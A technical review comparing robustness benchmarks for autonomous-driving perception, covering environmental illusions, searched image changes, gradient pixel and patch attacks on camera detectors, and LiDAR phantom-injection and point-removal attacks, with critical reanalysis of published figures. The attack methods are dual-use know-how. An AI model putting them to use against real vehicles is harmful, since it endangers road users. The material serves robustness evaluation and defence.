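### Shadows and reflections that resemble lanes

Unlike fog, which degrades the whole image, a shadow can leave the image sharp and still add a line that looks like a lane marking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, call such patterns environmental illusions. They chose 14 kinds based on US and British crash records, how often each appears in driving datasets, and failures of a driver-assistance system. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, uses the driving simulator CARLA to render the same road with and without an illusion, at five severities. It has 94 scenes, 40,000 clean training images and 50,292 test images.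 The images are synthetic, but they are scored in the lane tests like recorded frames.

*Accuracy* here is the share of lane points that the model places within 20 pixels of the correct position. A lane counts as found if more than 85% of its points are correct, and the *F1 score* combines precision and recall over whole lanes. Seven lane detectors lost an average of 5.3 points of accuracy and 10.5 points of F1:

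| Illusion | Accuracy lost (points) | F1 lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage, such as cracks and tyre marks | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic that hides the markings | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Shadows reduce accuracy more than any other illusion, and Zhang and colleagues call them the most disruptive, but reflections reduce F1 slightly more. Severity matters more than either illusion. Accuracy falls by 2.5 points at the mildest level and 19.1 at the most severe. If the loss rises with severity, weighting the five levels equally would give an average loss of at least 5.8 points, so the reported average of 5.3 must give extra weight to mild images.

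The driving tests show larger effects. Road damage affects the lane detectors least, yet in those scenes the driver-assistance system openpilot drifted more than 0.285 m sideways within 2.5 seconds in 92% of frames. LMDrive, which drives with a vision-language model, failed by the same standard in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% without. Zhang and colleagues ran each system on only eight selected scenes and started the car 5 to 10 m before the illusion, so these rates don't apply to ordinary roads. They also built a model road with real shadows and surface patches. A small robot car running one of the lane detectors completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. It could only choose left, right or straight every half second, and a production car would probably smooth out some of those errors.

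Vision-language models that answered questions about the scenes lost only 2.0 points on average in ChatGPT's grading. Given LMDrive's results, such grades are probably poor predictors of how a car will drive.

### Searching ordinary changes for the worst setting

In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues search over the strengths of image changes instead of using fixed ones. The changes they allow are a colour shift, a combination of scaling and shifting the image, and motion blur. The colour shift can rotate the hue by up to 54 degrees, change the saturation by up to 30% and move the brightness by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the six cameras has its own settings, so there are 18 numbers to choose. Trying just three values of each would take 387 million runs of the model per frame.

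The search needs a measure of damage that responds to small steps. mAP doesn't work well because it stays constant while a box drifts and then jumps when the box crosses the distance threshold. Wang and colleagues use this loss instead:

loss = the sum, over all real objects, of the distance to the nearest predicted box of the same class, capped at the matching threshold

If the threshold is 2 m and the nearest boxes to three objects are 0.4, 1.1 and 5 m away, the loss is 0.4 + 1.1 + 2 = 3.5. If a colour shift then pushes the second box out to 1.9 m, the number of matches is still two, but the loss rises to 4.3, and this increase guides the search towards more harmful shifts. Pushing the third box even further away doesn't raise the loss, because each distance is capped at the threshold.

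Their algorithm, SimpleDIRECT, then works as follows:

1. Treat all permitted settings as one 18-dimensional block and run the model at its centre.
2. Run the model at two more points along each dimension, a third of the block's width to either side of the centre.
3. Cut the block into thirds, so that each tested point becomes the centre of a smaller block. The most harmful points get the largest blocks.
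4. Record the steepest change in loss between each centre and its neighbours.
5. Among blocks of the same size, keep the one with the highest loss, and discard it if it has too little prospect of beating the best result so far. Rank the remaining blocks by loss + ½ × width × slope, an estimate of how high the loss might go inside the block.
6. Split the two highest-ranked blocks and the largest block, and repeat. Including the largest block keeps the search from ignoring unexplored settings.

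The method uses no gradients and needs only the model's predicted boxes and the labels, so it works on a black-box model. With at most 2,500 runs per frame, it gave these mAP scores for ten models on a small subset of the nuScenes validation data (the brackets distinguish versions of the same model):

| Model | Clean | Colour | Scale and shift | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolarFormer (VoVNet) | 42.9 | 32.9 | 11.9 | 27.2 |
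| PETR (VoVNet 1600) | 38.0 | 18.4 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| PolarFormer (ResNet-101) | 36.7 | 28.2 | 14.9 | 22.9 |
| ORA3D | 35.9 | 27.6 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| PETR (VoVNet 800) | 34.1 | 15.5 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| BEVFormer (base) | 31.9 | 18.7 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| DETR3D | 31.3 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| BEVDet | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PETR (ResNet-50) | 29.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 10.4 |
| BEVFormer (small) | 18.9 | 10.8 | 8.5 | 10.0 |

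Scaling and shifting degraded performance the most on average, but a 10% shift moves an image 1,600 pixels wide by 160 pixels, which looks more like a misaligned camera than ordinary driving. Independent settings for each camera also allow combinations that no single change in weather or light would produce.

BEVDet's fall to zero is the most striking result. Wang and colleagues write that BEVDet had shown considerable resistance to natural corruption in RoboBEV, which would make this a clear case of a weakness that only a search reveals. But RoboBEV's own figures contradict this. The BEVDet versions that Xie and colleagues tested kept only 46% to 56% of their clean NDS, compared with 71% for DETR3D, and only 17% to 25% in snow. Wang and colleagues suggest that BEVDet's training augmentation may explain the zeros, but a fault in the test set-up could also produce exact zeros under three unrelated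 changes, so the result needs repeating.

### How much the search adds

The fairest comparison gives random search the same 2,000 runs per frame as SimpleDIRECT. Wang and colleagues did this on five frames and counted how many predicted boxes still matched a real object. These are the averages for PETR with ResNet-50:

| Method | Colour | Scale and shift | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
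| Worse of the two fixed extremes | 23.4 | 19.2 | 36.0 |
| Random search | 24.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
| SimpleDIRECT | 23.2 | 14.4 | 21.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 | 15.6 | 23.2 |

For this model and a second version of PETR, random search found settings that did 78% to 92% as much damage as those SimpleDIRECT found. Most of the damage therefore comes from trying many settings and keeping the worst, and choosing them more cleverly adds less. Fixed extremes do nearly as much damage for colour but miss almost all the damage from blur. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results, found more damaging colour settings than SimpleDIRECT but took 55 minutes instead of about 10. SimpleDIRECT's scores are therefore only a lower bound on the damage these changes can do.

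The search seems to add more on the full validation set, but the random baseline there had only five tries per frame. Wang and colleagues searched on 300 of the 6,019 frames and reused each setting for the next 19 frames, or about ten seconds of driving. For a small BEVFormer that uses earlier frames, the best random scaling and shifting reduced mAP from 37.0 to 25.8, and the searched settings reduced it to 18.1. A single setting can therefore stay harmful long enough to affect a tracker. Without earlier frames, the model's mAP fell from 13.2 to less than 1 under all three changes. This is hard to reconcile with the smaller test, where settings searched for every frame left the same model with an mAP of at least 8.5.

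Random corruption seems to be a reasonable way to rank models. PolarFormer and DETR3D hold up well in both RoboBEV and the searched test, and BEVDet does badly in both. Random corruption is much less reliable for finding how far a model's performance can fall, especially when the damage depends on a particular combination of settings across cameras. A tester can recover much of that missing information by drawing many random settings per frame and reporting the worst result as well as the average. Neither approach accounts for how likely the harmful setting is on a real road. Adaptive stress testing tries to include that likelihood in the search.

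## Recorded-data tests with optimised pixel changes to camera images

Wang and colleagues searched over 18 settings per frame, but a pixel attack can change every colour value in the frame separately. Testing the values one at a time would take far too long, so most of these tests are white-box tests, which use the model's internals to compute the gradient of the loss for all the values in one backward pass.

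### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the gradient once, for a single step of size ε. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

next x = clip(current x + α × sign(g(current x)))

Here g is the gradient of the loss. The clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.

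Suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 1, and changing them by a and b changes the loss by 3a + b − 4ab. At the start the slopes are 3 and 1, so FGSM raises both pixels by 1, which changes the loss by 3 + 1 − 4 = 0. PGD with α = 0.5 also starts by raising both pixels, to +0.5. The slopes are then 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 and 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1, so the next step raises the first pixel and lowers the second. After four steps the changes are +1 and −1, and the loss has risen by 3 − 1 + 4 = 6, the maximum possible with ε = 1.

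FGSM can miss the worst inputs of real detectors in the same way. When Zhu and colleagues attacked BEVFormer with FGSM, its mAP fell to 5.4 out of 100 at ε = 2 but only to 6.6 at ε = 8. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the worst-case score cannot rise as ε grows. Ten-step PGD reduced the mAP to 0.7 and 0.2 at the same budgets, which shows that a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

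### Choosing what to damage

The tester has to choose whether to attack the class, position or confidence of a detector's boxes, or a combination of these.

Zhu and colleagues raise the same loss that each detector minimised in training. Such a loss usually also penalises boxes where there is no object, so the attack can succeed by hiding objects, moving them or inventing new ones. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, attack class and position separately. They match the model's boxes to the labelled objects by the distance between centres, and then maximise one of two losses:

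class loss = the mean, over the matched objects, of −log(confidence in the correct class)

position loss = the mean, over the matched objects, of the errors in position, heading and speed added together

If the confidence that an object is a car falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the class loss for that object rises from 0.11 to 1.20. Moving its box 2 m to the side leaves the class loss unchanged but adds 2 to the position loss. Phantom objects don't increase either loss, so the attack isn't optimised to create them.

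A loss based on confidence alone needs no labels. *Adv3D* (Li, Lian and Chen, 2023) pastes a rendered car into recorded frames and adjusts its texture to lower the confidence of every box the detector predicts. *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) inserts a rendered object next to other vehicles to lower the detector's confidence around the target vehicle, increase the error in that vehicle's position, and make the detector's overhead feature map as different as possible from that of the clean scene. The last change is meant to produce false objects elsewhere in the scene.

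### Patches for one frame or for a whole dataset

A patch attack changes a small area but can use any colours there. If m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and δ holds the patch's colours, the attacked image is:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × δ

The tester then adjusts δ with the same kind of gradient search. For a single frame, the tester tries to maximise the loss on that frame. Zhu and colleagues place a separate patch at the centre of every labelled object in every camera view. Each patch covers 1% to 10% of the object's box, and they adjust its colours in 20 steps.

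For a whole dataset, the tester looks for one pattern that works in many frames:

choose δ to maximise the mean, over all frames x, of the loss when δ is pasted into x

Zhu and colleagues use one 100 × 100 pixel patch for each object class and resize it for each object. A class-wide patch is not tailored to a particular frame, so it usually does less damage than a frame-specific one. When patches cover 5% of each object, BEVFormer scores 4.9 with frame-specific patches and 19.8 with class-wide ones.

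A patch also hides part of the object, which lowers the score even if the pattern is harmless. Xie and colleagues tested this on KITTI with PGD-Det, a single-camera detector whose name is unrelated to the attack. Its score for moderately difficult objects fell from 54.5 to 44.4 with random patches and to 37.2 with optimised ones, so more than half of the loss came from covering the objects. In *Adv3D*, pasting in a car with an ordinary texture reduced BEVDet's mAP from 30.7 to 23.4, and the optimised texture reduced it to 13.2. Part of the first drop comes from the scoring, since the labels don't include the added car and correctly detecting it counts as an error. Zhu and colleagues compare their patches only with clean frames, so their patch results combine the effects of the pattern and of covering the object.

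### Seven detectors under corruption and attack

In a 2023 study, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map makes a detector more or less robust. They ran seven detectors of similar size, with 37 to 60 million parameters, on the nuScenes validation set. They compared BEVDet and BEVDepth with FCOS3D, and BEVFormer with DETR3D, since neither FCOS3D nor DETR3D has a BEV map. BEVFormer and DETR3D both use transformers. TransFusion and BEVFusion add LiDAR, but only BEVFusion combines camera and LiDAR data in a BEV map.

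The table shows mAP. The corruption column is the average across twelve kinds of noise, blur and digital distortion at medium severity, and both attacks use ε = 1.

| Detector | BEV map | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | no | 29.8 | 8.2 | 16.9 | 9.3 |
| BEVDet | yes | 29.2 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| BEVDepth | yes | 33.2 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| DETR3D | no | 34.7 | 21.4 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
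| BEVFormer | yes | 37.0 | 23.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| TransFusion | no | 67.2 | 66.4 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| BEVFusion | yes | 68.5 | 65.6 | 48.1 | 30.7 |

In the paper's text, BEVFormer falls from 37.0 to 6.3 under PGD, but the tables list 6.3 under FGSM and 1.6 under ten-step PGD.

Among the camera-only detectors, those with a BEV map did better under corruption. BEVDet and FCOS3D have almost the same clean score, but BEVDet's average under corruption is 5 points higher. BEVFormer's advantage over DETR3D is less convincing, because BEVFormer leads by about 2 points with or without corruption. Zhu and colleagues also masked three of the six cameras and scored only objects in the areas where two cameras overlap. BEVFormer's NDS was 37.0 and DETR3D's was 32.0, but each is about 82% of the model's score on such objects with all cameras working.

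Under attack the order is reversed, and every BEV model scores below its counterpart. FCOS3D ranks last among the camera-only detectors under the twelve corruptions but first under PGD.

Very small pixel changes can seriously reduce detection accuracy. At ε = 0.1, PGD lowers BEVFormer's mAP from 37.0 to 15.7. A change this small can exist only inside the software, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number and would round the change away.

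Nobody can change every pixel by repainting the road, even at ε = 1, so a real attacker would have to alter the camera images in real time, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The tester also uses the correct labels and computes a new pattern for each frame. BEVFormer's score of 1.6 therefore shows that the model's output depends heavily on patterns people can't see, but like any component-level result, it does not predict crashes. Printed patches are more realistic, but a test that puts digital patches on every object in view at once still creates a scene that no driver will meet.

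### Is the BEV map to blame?

According to Zhu and colleagues, BEV models are weaker under attack because the map covers the whole area around the car, including the empty parts, and so contains redundant features that an attacker can corrupt. To support this, they measured how much PGD at ε = 1 changes the image features in DETR3D and BEVFormer, which both extract these features with the ResNet101 network. The average error over 200 samples was 4.75 for DETR3D and 4.80 for BEVFormer, so they conclude that the difference in robustness must arise later, when BEVFormer builds its map. Their visualisation of BEVFormer's map for an attacked frame also showed strong activity in empty areas and many false objects.

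This evidence is weak. Two changes of equal size can do very different amounts of harm, as the linear argument shows, so similar feature errors don't prove that the first stage is equally damaged. The visualisation is a single example, and there is no count of false objects for DETR3D to compare it with. The same attack also leaves little difference in mAP to explain, with DETR3D at 1.8 and BEVFormer at 1.6, although the gap in NDS is larger, at 15.9 against 11.7. A direct test would be to suppress the empty parts of the map and repeat the attack, which Zhu and colleagues did not do.

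FCOS3D and BEVDet differ much more under attack than without it, and the BEV map is only part of the reason. BEVDet used images of 704 × 256 pixels, far smaller than the 1600 × 900 that FCOS3D usually takes. When Zhu and colleagues retrained BEVDet with twice the image width and height, its NDS under PGD at ε = 1 rose from 6.8 to 10.8, compared with 19.1 for FCOS3D. Resolution accounts for about a third of the original gap. The size of the first-stage network may account for some of the rest, because BEVDet's parameter count matches that of a version with ResNet50, which is smaller than the ResNet101 in FCOS3D.

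The result also depends on the attack. With class-wide patches covering 5% of each object, BEVFormer scores 19.8 and DETR3D 15.5. Zhu and colleagues then made a more realistic patch by calculating where its corners would lie on the object in 3D and projecting them into each camera, which kept its shape correct across views and frames. When the same patches had to work throughout a scene, BEVFormer had an NDS of 35.0 and DETR3D 28.3.

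Zhu and colleagues attribute this reversal to BEVFormer's use of features from earlier frames. They tested this with a version that ignores earlier frames, which had an NDS of 30.3. Earlier frames therefore account for most of BEVFormer's lead over DETR3D, but BEVFormer is still 2 points ahead without them. If redundant map features were a general weakness, BEVFormer should have done worse here as well.

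### Which design choices seem to help

Xie and colleagues tested 17 versions of similar models in the same year, but on a small subset of nuScenes. Their PGD attack could change each pixel by up to ε = 5, apparently on the 0–255 scale, in steps of 0.1, so a pixel needs about 50 steps to reach that limit. The scores are averages over runs of 1 to 50 steps, so they include very mild attacks and are not worst-case results.

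These are the NDS figures for pixel attacks on the main models:

| Detector | Clean | Attack on class | Attack on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 39.5 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| PGD-Det | 40.9 | 17.0 | 11.1 |
| BEVDet (ResNet101) | 38.6 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| BEVDepth (ResNet101) | 41.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 |
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| BEVFormer, current frame only | 41.3 | 15.6 | 13.9 |
| BEVFormer with earlier frames | 51.8 | 13.3 | 13.1 |

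Xie and colleagues conclude that BEV models are more robust than others to attacks on position, but no more robust to attacks on class. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found BEV models more vulnerable in general. Part of the conflict comes from labelling, because Xie and colleagues count DETR3D as a BEV model and Zhu and colleagues don't. The two studies mostly agree on individual models. In Xie and colleagues' attacks on class, FCOS3D does better than BEVDet and BEVDepth, and DETR3D does better than BEVFormer, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests. In their attacks on position, DETR3D still does better than BEVFormer, and the only disagreement is that FCOS3D scores below both BEVDet and BEVDepth.

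The choice of loss probably explains this remaining difference. Zhu and colleagues raised the full training loss, which also increases when the detector reports false objects in empty space, while Xie and colleagues' position loss covers only real objects. FCOS3D estimates distance from a single image, so the positions it predicts may be easy to disturb.

Xie and colleagues also looked for design choices that help, and depth estimation is the clearest case. BEVDepth differs from BEVDet mainly in learning depth from LiDAR measurements during training. With ResNet50, BEVDepth's average NDS over all white-box attacks is 14.9, compared with 10.7 for BEVDet. DETR3D, which doesn't estimate depth explicitly, scores 17.6, or 19.5 when trained with rare object classes shown more often. Larger first-stage networks also helped, but BEVDepth rose only to 15.3 with ResNet101. Each comparison rests on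 one or two trained models and a small test set, so differences of a point or less mean little.

The benefit of using earlier frames depends on whether the attacker can alter them. For BEVDet and BEVDepth, Xie and colleagues attacked only the current frame. Adding a clean earlier frame raised BEVDet's score from 10.7 to 15.9 and BEVDepth's from 14.9 to 21.4, but this is an easier test because the attacker leaves part of the input alone. For BEVFormer, they attacked every frame. Using earlier frames lowered the large version's score from 15.9 to 14.5 but raised the small version's from 13.2 to 15.9. Wang and colleagues saw the same split in their search over colour, scaling and blur. Together with the patch results, this suggests that earlier frames help most when the attacker leaves some frames unaltered or has to keep the same pattern across frames.

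Some attacks in the study were weaker than they could have been. Xie and colleagues optimised a patch for each model over many images and then tried it on the other models. BEVDepth scored 23.8 with a random patch, 22.1 with its own optimised patch and 11.3 with the patch made for PGD-Det. A patch optimised with full access to BEVDepth should do at least as much damage as one made for another model, so the optimisation must have stopped far short of the worst pattern. DETR3D and PETR show the same problem. Xie and colleagues report that patches made for BEVDet and BEVDepth transfer poorly, but weak optimisation could explain this as well as any property of the models.

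*Adv3D* (2023) gives a third answer, reporting similar robustness with and without a BEV map, though its results favour BEVFormer. BEVFormer's mAP falls from 41.7 to 23.8, while DETR3D's falls from 34.7 to 13.4. Like the class-wide patches, the car's texture has to work in many scenes.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

All the detectors in these comparisons date from 2021 and 2022, but newer studies often reuse them. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) attacked FCOS3D and PGD-Det with FGSM, ten-step PGD and C&W, which balances damage to the detector's output against the size of the pixel change. The PGD attack reduced FCOS3D's score more than PGD-Det's. PGD-Det was slightly more accurate in Xie and colleagues' tests on clean images, so in this case the more accurate detector was also more robust.

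More recently, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested pixel attacks on four unprotected BEV models in *RESBev*, before trying out a repair. The models mark which parts of the overhead map contain vehicles, and the score is the IoU between the marked and true areas. GaussianLSS refines the older LSS by also modelling uncertainty in depth. The natural column averages seven corruptions, including fog, snow and failed cameras. All figures are averages over three severities, which for FGSM and PGD are ε = 1, 2 and 4.

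| Model | Clean | Natural corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 18.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 26.0 | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 11.9 |

GaussianLSS fits the pattern from 2023. It scores higher than LSS on clean images and under each of the seven natural corruptions, but lower under both FGSM and PGD. SimpleBEV has the best clean score by 9 points but scores well below BEVFormer under both corruption and attack. LSS scores between 8 and 11 under every disturbance, so brightening the image lowers its score about as much as PGD does. This may mean that the attacks were weak, or that even brightening takes the score nearly as low as it can go.

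Zhuo and colleagues' attacks do look weak against detection. Their PGD attack lowers BEVFormer's average NDS from 51.8 to 28.2, while Zhu and colleagues reduced a version of BEVFormer to 11.7 at ε = 1, the smallest of the three budgets. The loss that Zhuo and colleagues describe is meant for marking areas on a map, which may be why it harms detection less. An attack search gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, so Zhu and colleagues' result is the better guide to BEVFormer's worst case.

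In *SABER*, Li and colleagues digitally placed a plain grey cylinder beside each target vehicle as a control, then replaced it with an object whose shape and colours they had optimised over the whole training set. BEVFormer's mAP was 37.0 on clean frames, 35.2 with the grey cylinder and 21.0 with the optimised object. BEVDet's corresponding scores were 30.9, 27.5 and 16.0. Of the vehicles each model still detected beside the grey cylinder, the optimised object hid 25% from BEVFormer and 45% from BEVDet (at an IoU threshold of 0.3). In this test, unlike in the pixel attacks of 2023, the model with the better clean score was also harder to fool.

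BEVFormer does worse in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), which optimises the paint on whole vehicles. On clean images, its detection score of 61.8 is close to the 60.9 of CVT, another BEV model, but the attack reduces BEVFormer's score to 19.1 and CVT's to 30.7.

The 2023 finding that still holds is that a detector can match or beat another on clean images and still score worse under attack. It is still unclear whether a BEV map makes a detector more vulnerable, because the 2025 comparison used only detectors without one, and the three newer tests with camouflage, inserted objects or pixel changes used only BEV models. Answering this would require testing current detectors of both kinds, with the same image resolution and first-stage network, under an attack strong enough that more steps no longer lower the score.

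## Recorded-data tests of LiDAR and of combined sensors

A camera image has a fixed grid of pixels, so an attack can only change their values. A LiDAR frame is a list of points with no fixed length, so a tester can move points, remove them or add new ones. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes each of these as a change to the detector's digital input:

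moving: every point p becomes p + δ, where δ is at most ε long

removing: delete up to k chosen points

adding: insert up to k new points

*LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a framework for running such tests, gives typical budgets. It moves points by up to 5, 7 or 10 cm, using 40 steps of PGD. To remove points, it deletes those that most affect the loss in each of ten rounds, until 0.5% to 1.5% of all points are gone. In an average nuScenes frame, 1.5% is about 510 points. To add points, it places 300 in influential regions, then adjusts their positions within a limit of 0.3 to 0.7 m. A black-box version adds 20 points near a target object and improves their positions by trial and error, running the detector at most 1,000 times.

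### What a real sensor could have recorded

A real LiDAR could not produce many of these changes. It sends pulses in fixed directions, and each pulse normally measures the distance to the nearest surface. A plausible point must therefore lie along one of those directions, with no solid surface in front of it. Moving a point a few centimetres sideways can take it off those directions, and inserting a car behind a wall puts points where the wall would block the pulses.

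In ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues enforce both rules. The main scanner on Waymo's cars has 64 beams, and a full turn has about 2,651 horizontal steps, which makes about 170,000 directions. Each added point goes to the nearest direction, where there may already be one or more real points:

1. If the added point is farther away than every real point, the simulation discards it.
2. If it is nearer than all of them, it replaces them, although in 1% of cases the nearest real point survives as a second echo.
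3. If it falls between two real points, it stays, and the simulation deletes everything behind it.

The beam spacing also determines how many points a convincing phantom needs. At 20 m, neighbouring measurements are about 5 cm apart horizontally. They are about 11 cm apart vertically if the 64 beams are spread evenly over the 20 degrees that Sun and colleagues give for this scanner. The back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high would therefore return about 520 points at 20 m and about 930 at 15 m.

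Detectors that merge several LiDAR sweeps need consistent points in every sweep. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and optimised its colours and shape to make detectors miss it. When they simulated the cone separately from each earlier position of the sensor, the optimised cone lowered BEVFusion's confidence from 0.44 to 0.18. When they copied the current points into the earlier sweeps, confidence fell only from 0.39 to 0.25. Both tests used the same unoptimised and optimised cones, so copying the points made the measured effect more than 40% smaller.

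### Nine detectors in ATLAS

ATLAS produces twelve attacked versions of Waymo's validation recordings, with more than 460,000 point clouds in total. Each 20-second drive alternates between blocks of 32 clean frames and 32 attacked frames, and each block lasts about 3.2 seconds.

Six versions inject a phantom vehicle. Zhang and colleagues take the scan of a real vehicle from elsewhere in the dataset and replay it 15 to 20 m ahead of the test car and up to 3 m to either side. The phantom has 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points. The largest range is roughly the number of points a real car would return at that distance. In three versions the phantom keeps a constant distance from the test car. In the other three it stands still on the road like a parked car, and is 15 to 20 m ahead only in the last attacked frame. If the test car drives at 10 m/s, this phantom starts about 31 m farther away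 than that.

The other six versions hide a real vehicle by deleting points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, centred on that vehicle. The simulation follows measurements of a real laser device and deletes all points in a 20-degree sector but 90% in sectors of 50 or 60 degrees. The success rate excludes frames in which the simulated device fails to fire.

The table shows results for a parked phantom with 500–1,000 points and for three removal sectors. Clean mAP is out of 100 and includes Waymo's harder objects.

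| Detector | Frames used | Clean mAP | Phantoms accepted | Hidden, 10° | Hidden, 20° | Hidden, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 90% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (with cameras) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 84% | 100% | 68% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 87% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 75% | 94% | 59% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 85% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 84% | 100% | 71% |
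| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 72% | 99% | 54% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 73% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 68% | 99% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors with better benchmark scores resist removal better but are fooled more often by injected vehicles. The three highest-scoring detectors fit this pattern, but the number of frames a detector uses separates the injection results more cleanly than its benchmark score does. Single-frame detectors accepted 32% to 37% of the injected vehicles, while multi-frame detectors accepted 45% to 54%. DSVT accepted far fewer than MSF-8f, although its clean score is only 0.4 points lower. CenterPoint-4f accepted more than CenterFormer, although it scores slightly lower on clean data.

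The four multi-frame detectors are also closely related, because PTT and both versions of MSF start from boxes proposed by CenterPoint-4f, so the trend may largely reflect one design. One possible reason for the trend is that merging frames piles up the points of a parked phantom in one place, which makes it look more solid. Zhang and colleagues report a strong correlation (R² = 0.87) between the detectors' ranks under injection and under removal, but it does not involve their clean scores.

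Another reason the removal results may favour accurate detectors is that the success rate also counts vehicles the detector would have missed in the clean frame, and weaker detectors miss more vehicles.

At the largest point budget, CenterPoint detected 10% of the phantoms that kept a constant distance, compared with 32% of the parked ones. Distance may explain the gap, because a parked phantom is usually farther away and a distant car needs fewer points to look complete. The unusual movement of the constant-distance phantoms can't explain it, because CenterPoint uses a single frame.

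For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the phantom detections had a confidence above 0.7, so many would pass a simple confidence filter.

Earlier frames give multi-frame detectors limited protection during an attack, but the detectors recover quickly once it stops. With a 40-degree removal sector, CenterPoint-4f missed about 47% of the targets after one attacked frame and about 90% after four. When the next frame was clean, it missed only about 15%, although three of its four frames were still attacked. A tracker might follow a target through a short gap in detection, but Waymo's baseline tracker drops even its strongest track after about a second without a match, and these attacks can last three times as long.

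### Why mAP hardly moves

MSF-8f scored 74.4 on clean data and 74.1 with parked phantoms of 500–1,000 points, even though it accepted 54% of the phantoms. The box counts explain why the score fell so little.

Waymo's dataset has 6.1 million labelled vehicles in 230,000 frames, according to Sun and colleagues, or about 26.5 vehicles per frame. ATLAS adds one phantom in about 48% of frames, and MSF-8f accepts 54% of them:

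extra false boxes per frame = 0.48 × 0.54 ≈ 0.26

Suppose that the detector finds 75% of the real vehicles with a precision of 90%. It then outputs 19.9 correct boxes and 2.2 false ones per frame. The phantoms change its precision as follows:

before: 19.9 / (19.9 + 2.2) = 90.0%

after: 19.9 / (19.9 + 2.2 + 0.26) = 89.0%

If the effect is similar at other recall levels, AP for vehicles therefore falls by at most about one point. The usual Waymo mAP also includes pedestrians and cyclists, whose AP the phantoms barely affect, so it falls by about a third of a point. Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of 0.3. If MSF-8f had accepted every phantom, the same calculation gives a drop of only about 0.6 points.

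PTT's mAP rose from 74.9 to 75.0 with the smallest phantoms, although PTT accepted 14% to 21% of them. mAP counts a false vehicle in the car's path the same as any other false box, and real vehicles far outnumber the phantoms in a busy dataset.

The 54% could also be an underestimate, because ATLAS's strict overlap rule leaves out phantoms that the detector reports slightly out of place.

### Is pasting objects into training scenes the cause?

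Zhang and colleagues suspect a common training method called *ground-truth sampling*. Before training, developers cut the points of labelled objects out of their scenes and store them. During training, they paste random objects from this collection into other scenes, so that each frame contains more cars, pedestrians and cyclists. *Real3D-Aug* (2022) traces the method to the detector SECOND. The original version removes a pasted object that collides with another, but it doesn't check whether the sensor could have seen the object in its new position.

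Pasting cars into LiDAR scans closely resembles an injection attack. A detector that scores well by finding pasted cars may learn that any car-shaped group of points is a car, even where the surrounding points make that impossible.

The direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasting and then attack both. Zhang and colleagues did not do this. They inferred the cause from an experiment with a memory module called *Latent Occupancy Tracking* (LOT), which predicts which areas around the car should be occupied and filters out points that don't fit, before the detector proposes any boxes. They added it to PHiM and trained both versions on a twentieth of the Waymo data. These are the results on a fifth of the attacked data:

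| | PHiM | PHiM with LOT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mAP | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Phantoms accepted, parked, 100–200 points | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Phantoms accepted, parked, 300–500 points | 24.4% | 30.2% |
| Phantoms accepted, parked, 500–1,000 points | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| Vehicles hidden, 10° | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Vehicles hidden, 60° | 86.8% | 82.3% |

LOT made removal slightly harder but raised the share of accepted phantoms by an average of 2.4 percentage points over the six injection settings. Zhang and colleagues had considered whether the weakness to phantoms came from memory that accumulates errors or from training with pasted objects. Because LOT works within a single frame here, they consider accumulated errors an unlikely cause and conclude that the result supports the training explanation.

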